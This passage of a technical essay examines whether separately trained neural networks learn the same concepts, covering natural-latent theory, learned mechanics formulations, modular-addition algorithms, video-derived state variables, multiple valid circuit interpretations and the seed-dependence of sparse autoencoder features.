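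Total error is the sum of the last three columns of the table. Readers have since reduced the constant to 96, and it can't be less than about 1.9. In the rain example, replacing the regional weather with rain in the first village raises the total error only from 0.34 to 0.47. But even with a constant of 96 the guarantee is weak, because the stochastic latent variable's total error must be down to about 0.01 bits before the bound on the deterministic variable's error falls to 1 bit.

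### What the theorem takes for granted

Alice and Bob have to make the same predictions, and even very small differences can matter. An earlier post, *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, gives a counterexample. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are million-bit messages at the two ends of a cable. Alice is almost certain that the cable copies the message exactly. Bob is almost certain that it is broken and that the output is unrelated to the input. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵. By a standard measure, their predictions are about 50 bits apart, which is tiny compared with a million. Yet the million-bit message itself is very nearly a natural latent for Alice, while a constant, which carries no information, is very nearly one for Bob.

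Some readers replied that Alice and Bob should have different concepts, because they believe such different things about the cable. This seems right, and Wentworth and Lorell grant that the two people's predictions are intuitively very different. A large disagreement can amount to only a few bits, so the example doesn't show that people who agree in the ordinary sense will have alien concepts. It does rule out the general bound Wentworth and Lorell had wanted. As a partial remedy, they offer a particular way to construct latent variables so that similar predictions do lead to similar concepts, but this guarantee weakens as the number of observable parts grows.

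The theorem requires models to make equal predictions, so it may not apply to models in a Rashomon set, whose predictions can differ. Experiments are needed to determine whether the latent variables of these models are still similar.

Alice and Bob must also divide the world into the same parts, and a different division can give a different natural latent. If X₁ is the positions of all the molecules in an ideal gas and X₂ is their velocities, the two are independent at equilibrium, whatever the temperature, so a constant is a natural latent. Temperature still satisfies mediation, but we can't work it out from the positions. It becomes a natural latent only if we divide the gas into regions of space.

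The same problem affects mental tests. Verbal ability V, if we round it enough, is approximately a natural latent over two long series of purely verbal tests. If the tests in both series instead draw equally on verbal ability and mathematical ability M, as word problems do, the natural latent is the general factor G. If both series contain many verbal tests and many mathematical ones, it is the pair (V, M). But that pair carries the same information as (G, D), so the theorem gives no reason to prefer either rotation. This is close to Thurstone's complaint that each set of tests can have its own common factor.

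A reader, Adragna, raises a related worry about which natural latents an advanced AI system would learn. Any collection of dogs has something in common, but so does the smaller collection of gray, three-legged dogs, and a dataset contains a huge number of such collections. One possible answer is that some natural latents hold over much larger parts of the world, which makes them more useful. Wentworth and Lorell also suggest that systems with limited capacity will tend to use natural latents, because these are the smallest variables that explain the dependence between parts. Both suggestions are plausible, but the theorem doesn't determine which parts of the world a learner will compare.

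A guaranteed translation may also be hard to find. By the theorem, Alice's latent variable is a function of Bob's, but that function could be extremely complicated. If Bob stored the temperature in encrypted form, he would have all the information Alice needs, but she might never be able to read it. Even without encryption, the agents still have to work out which of their words refer to which natural latents, as Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge.

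Despite these limits, the theorem gives selective realists some help in predicting which parts of a theory will survive. If a quantity explains the dependence between two parts of the world and we can measure it from either part, any later theory that makes the same predictions about those parts and fully explains their dependence must contain enough information to recover that quantity. Temperature meets these conditions for separate regions of a gas, but absolute velocity in Newton's mechanics does not, because no observation of either region reveals its value. If a later theory corrects the old predictions, the theorem alone does not guarantee that the quantity survives.

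## Whether separately trained networks learn the same theory

Several research groups have trained separate networks on the same task and compared what happens inside them. The *universality hypothesis* holds that networks trained on similar data form similar internal mechanisms. Experiments on mechanics, arithmetic and video have given different answers, partly because the researchers compared different things.

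### Learning mechanics from 172 terms

In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) trained many copies of a network on mechanics problems, changing only the random seed. Each copy received a body's position x and velocity v and had to predict its acceleration a.

It does this in two stages. A small neural network first calculates a single number S from x and v, and each physical system has its own function S. A final layer, which all the systems share, then works out the acceleration from the rates at which S changes. Let S_x be the rate at which S changes with x, S_xx the rate at which S_x changes with x, and so on. The layer starts from the four quantities x, v, S_x and S_v. It multiplies each of them by none, one or two of six factors, which are S_xx, S_vv, S_xv and their inverses. This gives

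4 + 6 × 4 + 6 × 6 × 4 = 172

terms, and the predicted acceleration is a weighted sum of them. Training adjusts the weights and the functions S, which together make up the network's theory.

Both standard formulations of mechanics are available in this framework. If T is kinetic energy and V is potential energy, they are

Hamiltonian: S = T + V and a = −S_x

Lagrangian: S = T − V and a = (S_x − S_xv · v) / S_vv

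For a body of mass 1 on a spring of stiffness 1, the true acceleration is −x, and both rules give it, as do many others. If S = ½x² + ½v², then S_x = x and S_xx = S_vv = 1, so −x, −S_x, −S_xx · x and −S_x/S_vv are all equal. One network predicted the spring's motion accurately using 42 significant terms, although one would have been enough. Most of its terms were strongly correlated because they were different expressions for the same few quantities. As long as the spring is the only system, these rules differ in little more than notation.

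A second system, such as a pendulum, can separate some of these rules. In suitable units, the pendulum's acceleration at angle x is −sin x. At an angle of 2 radians, the rule a = −x predicts −2, but the correct value is −0.91. The rule a = −S_x still works, because the pendulum has its own S, in which 1 − cos x replaces ½x². The underdetermination between these two rules was therefore transient.

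Fu and colleagues added systems one at a time and trained for 10,000 steps at each stage. The systems were a spring, a pendulum, a body moving under gravity, and a relativistic spring, which moves at speeds near the speed of light. The results depended strongly on the seed. One network learned the spring but failed on the pendulum, another failed on gravity, and a third failed on the relativistic spring. A fourth failed early but recovered while training on more systems. In one successful network they examined closely, the number of significant terms fell from 20 to 6 for the spring, from 12 to 7 for the pendulum, and from 10 to 5 for gravity.

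They then repeated the experiment with 1,000 seeds and two more systems, both invented. A network counted as correct if its mean squared error was below 5 × 10⁻³ on every system introduced so far, which is a typical error of at most about 0.07. The share of networks correct at a given stage sometimes rose, although the share correct at every stage so far could only fall. The average number of significant terms kept falling but was still above six at the end.

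New systems rule out theories, as the pendulum shows, but they may not be the only reason for this fall. Each one also adds 10,000 training steps under a penalty on large weights, and the number of significant terms fell even during training on the spring alone. To separate the two causes, we would need networks trained for equally long on a single system.

### Fifty networks compared

Fu and colleagues also trained 50 networks on each of the first four systems separately. The weights differed greatly between networks. To look for agreement despite these differences, they recorded how much each of the 172 terms contributed to the prediction at 512 data points. They then found the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of contributions that varied most across the points. In most networks, this component accounted for more than 80% of the variation. Its values were strongly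 correlated between most pairs of networks, though sometimes with the sign reversed. They conclude that "two AI scientists do agree".

This is weaker evidence than it seems. A network's contributions add up to its predicted acceleration, and all accurate networks predict nearly the same acceleration. Suppose one network uses only the term −x for the spring and another uses only −S_x. Both contributions equal −x at every point, so their correlation is 1, even though the rules are different and only the second can be extended to the pendulum. According to an appendix to the paper, the first principal component mainly tracks the true acceleration in the simple one-dimensional systems. The correlations therefore largely confirm that the networks make nearly the same predictions, which we already knew from their low losses. Removing the part that tracks the acceleration and comparing what is left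 would be more informative.

The networks were also more alike than a group of human scientists would be, because they all had the same design and the same 172 terms. Fu and colleagues report that agreement seemed to increase with network size in their first trials, and that other designs were much less stable in training.

### Hamiltonian or Lagrangian

To classify the theories, Fu and colleagues approximated each learned S by c₁T + c₂V. They called a network Hamiltonian if c₁ and c₂ had the same sign and Lagrangian if the signs were opposite. Over 90% of the networks trained on only the spring or the pendulum were Hamiltonian. Once gravity and later systems were added to the training, the networks shifted towards Lagrangian theories. Fu and colleagues suggest that the Lagrangian description is the only accurate one in a rich space of theories.

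For the simplest systems, the sign may mean very little. Consider three possible functions for the spring:

S = ½x² + ½v²

S = ½x² − ½v²

S = ½x²

The first counts as Hamiltonian, the second as Lagrangian, and the third as neither. But with the rule a = −S_x, all three predict exactly −x, because S_x doesn't depend on the part of S that contains only v. The data do not determine the sign, so the 90% figure reflects the training procedure. Fu and colleagues also found that many learned functions were close to the third kind, on the border between the two categories, where a tiny change in one coefficient could reverse a network's label.

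The choice of coordinates also favored the Lagrangian. Hamilton's equations use momentum, but the networks received velocity. The two are equal for a body of mass 1 at ordinary speeds. In units where the speed of light is 1, however, a relativistic body of mass 1 has momentum v/√(1 − v²), which is 0.75 when v = 0.6. The correct acceleration of the relativistic spring is

a = −x(1 − v²)^(3/2)

or about −0.51x at this speed. If S is the energy, the rule a = −S_x gives −x, nearly twice as much. The Lagrangian rule gives the correct value, because it is designed to work with positions and velocities. Fu and colleagues acknowledge this. They say that their coordinates "forbid" the Hamiltonian expression from reaching a low loss, and that the shift is therefore not very surprising. Coordinates can't explain why the shift began with gravity, though, since velocity and momentum are still equal there.

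Nor do the coordinates make the Lagrangian the only option, because nothing forces S to be the energy. For the relativistic spring we can choose

S = ½x²(1 − v²)^(3/2)

and a = −S_x is then exactly right. In fact, this rule can fit any motion in one dimension, if we let S be minus the integral of the acceleration over x. A single term therefore fits all six systems. The closely examined network also kept the term x/S_vv, which suggests another possibility. With

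S = −½v² · x/sin x

the rule a = x/S_vv gives −sin x, the correct acceleration of the pendulum at any angle short of half a turn. We don't know that the network had learned this function, which is neither the energy nor the Lagrangian. But the example conflicts with the paper's conclusion that the 172 terms appear to contain no third description of mechanics. The order of training matters too. Fu and colleagues found that networks that started with harder systems relied more on S_x and v, and less on x.

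They also ran a more detailed test than the one based on signs. For the successful networks, they measured how well the 172 contributions could reproduce the two terms in the Lagrangian rule, or the single term −S_x in the Hamiltonian rule. A score of 1 is a perfect fit.

| System | Lagrangian fit | Hamiltonian fit |
|---|---|---|
| Relativistic spring | 0.9999 | 0.9995 |
| First invented system | 0.9835 | 0.8205 |
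| Second invented system | 0.9306 | 0.8734 |
| Double pendulum | 0.9712 | 0.7317 |

On the relativistic spring both fits are almost perfect, so a difference of 0.0004 doesn't justify calling the networks Lagrangian. The double pendulum, in which a second pendulum hangs from the end of the first, gives much better evidence. There, the Lagrangian rule leaves about 3% of the variation unexplained and the Hamiltonian rule about 27%. The Lagrangian fit is more flexible, since it can divide the contributions between two terms, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because when Fu and colleagues tried random pairs of terms instead, the fit usually failed on new data.

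We can see why the single term struggles by considering small swings. If the two arms have equal lengths and carry equal weights, the accelerations of their angles are, in suitable units,

a₁ = −2x₁ + x₂

a₂ = 2x₁ − 2x₂

If a₁ and a₂ both came from one function S by the rule a = −S_x, then a₁ would have to change with x₂ at the same rate as a₂ changes with x₁, because S has the same mixed second derivative in either order. But the first rate is 1 and the second is 2, so no such S exists, although one always does in one dimension.

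The data therefore count against the rule a = −S_x in these coordinates, but not against Hamiltonian mechanics. For small swings the momenta are p₁ = 2v₁ + v₂ and p₂ = v₁ + v₂, and Hamilton's equations predict the same motion when used with these momenta. The two formulations may differ in other ways, but for these systems we can translate one into the other. Fu and colleagues propose letting future networks learn their own coordinates, which would be a fairer test of whether they tend to learn the Lagrangian rather than the Hamiltonian.

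The networks that failed on new systems made different predictions from the others. Among those that succeeded, some differences were only in how the same quantities were expressed, and others may have been between mechanisms that the data could not distinguish. The agreement that Fu and colleagues measured is mostly about the accelerations.

### Two ways to add on a clock

On a 12-hour clock, three hours after 10 is 1, which is an example of modular addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to do modular addition on a clock with 59 hours. Earlier work had found a network that does this by adding angles, which Zhong and colleagues call the *Clock* algorithm. They reported that some networks use a second method, the *Pizza* algorithm.

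Both algorithms place the numbers around a circle. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The Clock algorithm adds these to get 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. Since the network stores a point's coordinates rather than its angle, it has to multiply coordinates together, using identities such as

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

The Pizza algorithm instead takes the point halfway between the two numbers. For 10 and 3, this midpoint is in the direction of 15° from the center. For 9 and 4, which also add up to 1, it is in the direction of 195°, exactly opposite. In general, the midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the center, so the network only needs to work out which line the midpoint is on. Doubling either 15° or 195° gives 30°. The network can double an angle t approximately with the formula

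|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

which needs absolute values but no multiplication of one input by the other.

The algorithms give each possible answer c a score, and the network picks the highest. If w is the angle between consecutive numbers, the scores are

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Both scores are normally highest when c is the correct answer, but the extra factor in the Pizza score shrinks as a and b move toward opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 2 and 8 are exactly opposite, so their midpoint is the center and every answer scores zero. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but the factor can still be as low as 0.03. The networks compensate by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. Zhong and colleagues found that one Pizza network was 32.8% accurate when restricted to a single circle, 91.4% accurate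 with three circles, and 100% accurate when complete.

Their networks were *transformers*, the type behind most language models. In a transformer's *attention* step, the network calculates from its inputs how much weight to give each one, which lets it multiply one input by another. Networks with ordinary attention tended toward Clock, and networks with fixed attention toward Pizza. For a typical network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from one circle, and the Clock formula about 75%. The researchers also measured how much the correct answer's score depended on the distance between a and b, on a scale from 0 (entirely) to 1 (not at all). The result was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the one with ordinary attention.

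On this account, equally accurate networks had different mechanisms, and a small change in design determined which one training produced. But the two algorithms don't cover everything the networks learned. Only 34% of the one-layer networks and between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones placed the numbers on clear circles. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the detailed study of these for later.

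McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They compare this algorithm to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

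The theorem can't split up 59, which is prime, but combining circles can narrow down the answer in a similar way. On a circle where each number is 17 places after the previous one, the closest numbers to 0 are 7 and 52, followed by 14 and 45. On a circle where each is 3 places after the previous one, the closest are 20 and 39, followed by 19 and 40. If the answer is 0, units that respond to a short stretch of the first circle may also respond to 7, 14, 45 and 52, while units for the second may also respond to 19, 20, 39 and 40, so 0 is the only number that both groups of units respond to.

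McCracken and colleagues allow that the lower-level steps can differ a lot, just as two programs can carry out the same search with different data structures. This makes their claim easier to accept but less informative, since any two correct methods are the same if we describe them vaguely enough. The account is useful because it has testable consequences. It implies that the number of circles a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of hours, which is roughly what they found. When they used 66 hours, a number that can be divided evenly, all the types of network they tried tended to use circles that divide it.

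Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, go further and say that the Clock algorithm does not occur naturally. They downloaded two of Zhong and colleagues' trained networks, one of each kind, and looked at the inputs to the units in the layer after attention. Pairs with the same sum would be at the same point on the edge of a circle if the network had already added the angles, whereas the pairs would fill a disk if it had averaged the two positions. They found a disk in both networks, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variation. The supposed Clock network also responded most strongly when a and b were close together, a pattern that Zhong and colleagues had treated as characteristic of Pizza.

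This is strong evidence against the original explanation of what attention does, because it comes from the same networks. But it concerns only one layer and doesn't explain the differences Zhong and colleagues measured in the scores. McCracken and colleagues found that later layers of transformers also contain units that respond directly to the sum a + b, so those differences may arise after the layer with the disk.

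The newer paper also describes a network with a different internal geometry. This network receives the representations of a and b side by side rather than added together, and its units trace out a torus, the surface of a doughnut. 10 + 3 and 3 + 10 are different points on the torus but the same point on the disk. No relabeling of units turns one geometry into the other, so the networks differ in mechanism. The paper treats the disk as a projection of the torus and counts both as members of one family, which is reasonable, but the family still contains more than one mechanism.

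All these networks can answer all 3,481 (59 × 59) questions correctly, but we can sometimes tell them apart by their output scores, without examining their internals. Clock and Pizza would be different mechanisms if networks used both, but some of the reported difference probably came from how the researchers interpreted the networks.

### Variables extracted from video

Fu and colleagues gave their networks positions and velocities, whereas Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) tried to find a system's *state variables* from video in *Automated discovery of fundamental variables hidden in experimental data*. State variables are a set of quantities that completely describe a system at a given moment, without redundancy. A double pendulum has four: the angles of its two arms and the speeds at which those angles change.

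Kramer, in *Learning state variables for physical systems*, describes the method in three steps:

1. A network learns to predict the next frame of the video. On the way, it has to compress its input into a list of numbers much shorter than the list of pixels.
2. An algorithm estimates how many variables are needed by looking at the distances between neighboring lists. If the lists lie along a curve, doubling the search distance roughly doubles the number of neighbors. If they lie on a surface, it roughly quadruples it.
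3. A second network compresses the lists further, into that number of variables.

For the double pendulum, the estimate was 4.7 variables. According to Columbia Engineering (2022), whose researchers led the work, the team considered this close enough to four. Two of the resulting variables roughly matched the angles of the arms. The team compared the other two with velocities, energies and various combinations of known quantities, but found no perfect match. When they restarted the program, it found the same number of variables, but different ones.

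Such differences are what we should expect if training only rewards good predictions. Suppose that an ordinary pendulum has angle x and velocity v, and that a network uses

q = x + v and r = x − v

If x and v are uncorrelated and have equal variance, each new variable correlates with each old one at only about 0.71 in absolute value. Yet q and r together contain the same information as the original pair, like the rotated factors behind the test scores. A network can also mix the variables nonlinearly, as in the proof about disentangled representations, and such mixtures are much harder to recognize.

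We should therefore compare the whole sets of variables to find out whether the machine's differ from the physicist's only in notation. If the four numbers together determine both angles and both velocities, and vice versa, each description can be translated into the other. The good predictions suggest that this is at least approximately true. A set without the velocities, for example, would be the same for a pendulum swinging left and one swinging right through the same position, so it could not be used to predict the next frame. The two mysterious variables may then be complicated mixtures of familiar ones, but the failure to match them one at a time shows neither this nor that the program found new physics.

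Columbia Engineering drew a bolder conclusion from the restarts, saying that there are alternative ways to describe the universe and that ours may not be perfect. The first part is true in the sense that physicists already use different sets of variables for one system, as when they replace velocities with momenta, but the alternatives need not disagree about anything. Hod Lipson, who directs the laboratory, made the more interesting suggestion that some phenomena may seem complicated because we describe them with the wrong variables. He could be right even if the sets are equivalent, because an equation that is short in one set can be very long in another.

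Some equivalent sets are also easier to use than others. If a network gives an arm's angle as a number from 0 to 360, the number jumps whenever the arm passes a certain point, although the arm moves smoothly. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) describes a later method that extracts variables that change smoothly over time. This requirement rules out many awkward choices, but not q and r, which change as smoothly as x and v.

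Kramer points out that the extracted variables have no units and that an expert still has to interpret them. Interpreting them is hardest where no accepted set of variables exists. The program returned 8 variables for a lava lamp, 8 for a waving inflatable figure, and 24 for a fire. Nobody can check these against a textbook, but researchers could test whether the variables from one run determine those from another. If they do, the runs differ only in notation, even if nobody can say what the variables mean.

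## Several valid readings of a single network

The Rashomon effect concerns many models of one dataset. In *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), for example, 30 recurrent networks all performed a task perfectly, but the smallest set of units that carried the relevant variable had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. A different kind of multiplicity arises when researchers have several explanations of how a single trained network works. If those explanations are equally good, it may be a mistake to speak of "the machine's concept", even when we know the value of every weight.

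*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes as a paradox the fact that we know exactly what each part of a neural network computes, but it is not obvious how to turn this into an understanding of the whole. Mechanistic interpretability aims to provide that understanding by finding a simpler algorithm that describes what happens inside the network.

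### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation meets the field's own standards. They used networks small enough for a computer to check a very large share of the candidate explanations. Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs A and B is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network has two inputs, two layers of three hidden units each, and one output.

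XOR can be built from simpler operations in several ways, such as

(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

A complete explanation includes the algorithm the network uses and where in the network each step takes place. Researchers look for such an explanation in two ways.

Some researchers first look for a *circuit*, a part of the network that connects the inputs to the output, and run it with everything else removed. The *circuit error* is the share of inputs for which the circuit's answer differs from the full network's, so a circuit that differs on one of the four inputs has an error of 0.25. They then interpret each unit in the circuit as a logic gate. A unit's value is 1 when its activity is above some cutoff and 0 when it is below, and this value must follow from the values of the units that feed into it.

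Others start with an algorithm and look for units that correspond to its intermediate steps. They test a proposed match by measuring its *interchange intervention accuracy*. Suppose we think certain units represent "A or B" in the first algorithm above.

1. We run the network on the input (0, 0), for which "A or B" is 0, and record the activity of those units.
2. We run it on (1, 0), for which "A or B" is 1, but overwrite the units with the recorded activity.
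3. In the algorithm, changing "A or B" from 1 to 0 here changes the answer from 1 to 0. We check whether the network's output changes in the same way.

With four inputs, there are 4 × 4 = 16 such pairs. The accuracy is the share of pairs for which the network and the algorithm agree. If the accuracy is 1 for every intermediate step, the algorithm is perfectly *causally aligned* with the network.

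In one XOR network, uniqueness failed in four ways:

- *Several circuits.* 85 different circuits had an error of zero.
- *Several interpretations of a circuit.* Each of these circuits had 535.8 valid interpretations on average, or 45,543 in total.
- *Several algorithms.* Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms, and both were perfectly aligned with the network.
- *Several locations.* They found 159 perfect ways of matching the two algorithms to units, including more than one for each algorithm.

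Another network of the same size had 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 interpretations. Of the 56 logical formulas for XOR tested on this network, four were perfectly aligned with it.

When Méloux and colleagues increased each hidden layer of a network from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches between algorithms and units rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

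### How different the explanations are

The counts exaggerate the disagreement, much as counts of decision trees do. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit. In two of them, a unit receives the values "not both" (0 only if A and B are both 1) and "neither" (1 only if A and B are both 0). The unit computes "not both, or neither" in one interpretation and copies "not both" in the other. These gates give the same value for every input, because "not both" is 1 whenever "neither" is 1. If we treat interpretations as the same when they give every unit the same values on all four inputs, the 24 reduce to 6.

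These six differ only in their cutoffs. One hidden unit in the first layer, for instance, is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one is 1, and least active when both are 1. With a low cutoff the unit computes "not both", and with a high cutoff it computes "neither". Both descriptions are correct but incomplete, because the unit's activity reflects how many inputs are 1. A variable with three values would capture this, but the researchers allowed only variables with two.

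The 85 circuits may also conflict less than they seem to. Two circuits can each compute XOR alone, and the complete network may use parts of both. The claims conflict only if each circuit is supposed to be the only mechanism. Méloux and colleagues point out that researchers often write as if there were only one, with phrases such as "discover the circuit".

This does not remove all of the multiplicity. The two XOR algorithms above have different intermediate steps, so the answer to whether the network computes "A or B" before producing its output depends on which algorithm one uses to interpret it.

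### Evidence from language models

Networks with a handful of units are far smaller than language models, but some evidence suggests that the problem persists in larger networks. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) studied Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. When the input text varied but the task stayed the same, the search method returned circuits that had different components but were functionally interchangeable. A researcher could easily mistake these circuits for specialized mechanisms that each handle one kind of text.

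*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that varying seven defensible choices in a circuit analysis produced different circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. Someone who has to give a regulator one explanation of a model could therefore reach a different conclusion by making another reasonable choice.

The number of alternative explanations also depends on the question we ask the model. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) studied language models from three families and tested every subset of the neuron groups that an ordinary analysis would identify as responsible for an answer. Alternative explanations were common when the model had low confidence in its answer and less common when it had high confidence.

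Quine raised a similar problem about language in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. As *Concept Alignment* (2024) explains, the word could mean a rabbit, a stage in a rabbit's life or an undetached part of a rabbit, and each translation fits everything the linguist could learn from the speaker's behavior. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) compares this linguist with engineers who want to know what a machine's internal categories refer to. But the engineers have evidence the linguist lacked, because they can change the activity inside a network and see what happens. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) argues that such interventions can reveal mechanisms rather than just patterns of input and output. In the second XOR network, interventions ruled out 52 of the 56 formulas, leaving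 four.

### Asking whether two interpretations are equivalent

Even if a network has many valid interpretations, we can still ask whether two networks have equivalent ones. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, count two interpretations as equivalent if every model that fits one also fits the other. With this definition, we can compare interpretations instead of searching for a single correct one, much as theoretical equivalence lets us group different formulations of a theory.

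Nobody can list every model that fits an interpretation, so Sun and Toneva approximate the comparison. They make a copy of a model and alter components that play no part in the behavior they are studying, which should leave the interpretation unchanged. They then measure how well a linear transformation maps one model's internal activity onto another's. If two models have equivalent interpretations, the first should be about as close to the second as to an altered copy of itself.

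Each round makes this comparison once from the side of each model. If s is the number of comparisons in n rounds in which the altered copy is closer, the score, which they call *congruity*, is

1 − |s/n − 1|

When the copy is closer half the time, s/n and the score are both 1. When it is always closer, s/n is 2 and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tested the method on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count duplicates. They made 100 networks for each algorithm. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. The score can therefore show whether two different algorithms are similar, as well as whether two networks use the same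 one.

They then studied language models completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier studies had found that the GPT-2 models they tested solve this task with one circuit and the Pythia models with another. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with the earlier studies, but models in one family also share most of their design and training data, which could itself make their internal activity similar. Two of the Pythia models were also unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, which Sun and Toneva could not explain.

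A third test compared how GPT-2 predicts the next word with how it identifies parts of speech. The average congruity was 0.48. It was significantly higher for punctuation that ends a sentence and for closing brackets, which depend mostly on grammar, but not for articles or prepositions.

Sun and Toneva also prove bounds that relate the similarity of networks' internal activity to the equivalence of their interpretations. The bounds become weak if the interpretations are vague. At the extreme, every accurate network fits the interpretation "the network gives the right answer", so we learn nothing about two networks' mechanisms from knowing that they share it. The same is true if we place no limits on how an algorithm's steps may correspond to a network's activity. A 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues, which Sun and Toneva cite, implies that almost any network can then be matched to any algorithm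 for its task, under mild assumptions.

The method lets us compare two models without interpreting either one first. However, we need to know which components we can alter without affecting the behavior, so we must first find a circuit. If several circuits work, different researchers may alter different components and get different scores. A high score also does not determine which of the many equivalent or competing descriptions to use.

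### Features that change with the random seed

Researchers who study language models often look for *features*, which are properties of the input that a network keeps track of. A single unit is seldom a good guide to them, because it may respond to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small additional network that rewrites the activity h of many units as a sum of patterns:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + ...

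Each d is a feature's characteristic pattern of activity, or direction, and z is the strength of that feature for the current word. The constant b is the same for all words. The set of directions, called the *dictionary*, may have tens of thousands of entries, but training makes nearly all the z's zero for any one word. Some researchers hoped this method would find the features a network really uses.

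Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training autoencoders on the same network with the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if the other autoencoder had one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it, meaning their directions are within about 46° of each other. This is close in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular.

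Two runs on a small Pythia model, each with a dictionary of about 32,000 features, shared 42% of their features. Two runs on the larger Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000, shared only 30%. Even with nine runs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the others. Some of these had clear meanings, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its best match in another run responded to characters inside longer words.

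Other studies have found more agreement. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with about 16,000 features. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%. The two studies differ in their models, dictionary sizes and precise definitions of a match, so we can't directly compare their percentages.

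The unstable features also mattered less. They were active on fewer words and more often responded to spelling or punctuation. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable features worsened GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

Many unstable features also seem to be different descriptions of the same activity. Their individual directions changed between runs, but together they covered largely the same region of activity space, much like the rotated factors behind the test scores. To see whether this explanation could work, the researchers made artificial data from 100 known features. Eighty pointed in generic directions in a 32-dimensional space, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but a feature in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Crowding features into a small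 space is therefore enough to make them unstable, but the experiment does not show that it causes all the instability in GPT-2.

How much the features vary also depends on the type of autoencoder. The types differ in how they limit the number of active features. The table gives results for the same layer of GPT-2, and its third column shows how much of the variation in GPT-2's activity each autoencoder reproduces.

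| Type | Active features per word | Variation reproduced | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with a penalty on activity | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

In this comparison, the types with more stable features reproduce the activity less accurately. Stable features therefore aren't necessarily the network's own, because a restrictive method can produce the same imperfect answer every time. Stability is still a useful check. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, few features were stable. An automated procedure still produced high-scoring descriptions of many features, so a plausible description is weak evidence that a feature is real.

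More training helps only up to a point. With TopK autoencoders, about 8% of features were still unstable after training on ten billion words and word fragments. Gerasimov and colleagues had more success pooling the features from several runs, keeping those that reappeared most often, and briefly training a new autoencoder that started from them. Its features were more stable than those of the original autoencoders, and it was nearly as accurate.

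### Features that change with the size of the dictionary

The size of the dictionary affects which features we find. An earlier study found a feature that responded to base64, a way of writing data as text. In a larger dictionary it split into three features, one each for letters, digits and encoded characters. If larger dictionaries only divided features more finely, we might hope to eventually reach a set of basic parts.

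In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue that sparse autoencoders don't find a canonical set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of parts that can't be divided further. They compared autoencoders with between 768 and 98,304 features on GPT-2 by moving features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some features reduced the smaller autoencoder's error, which showed that it had been missing information, while others increased the error because they repeated something it already represented.

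Larger dictionaries also combine features. Suppose a network represents circles, squares and triangles, each of which can be red, green or blue. A small dictionary can use six features, three for color and three for shape, and needs two of them to describe a blue square. A larger dictionary can have a feature for each of the nine combinations and needs only one. Since training rewards descriptions with few active features, it favors the nine combinations, even though "blue square" is less basic than "blue".

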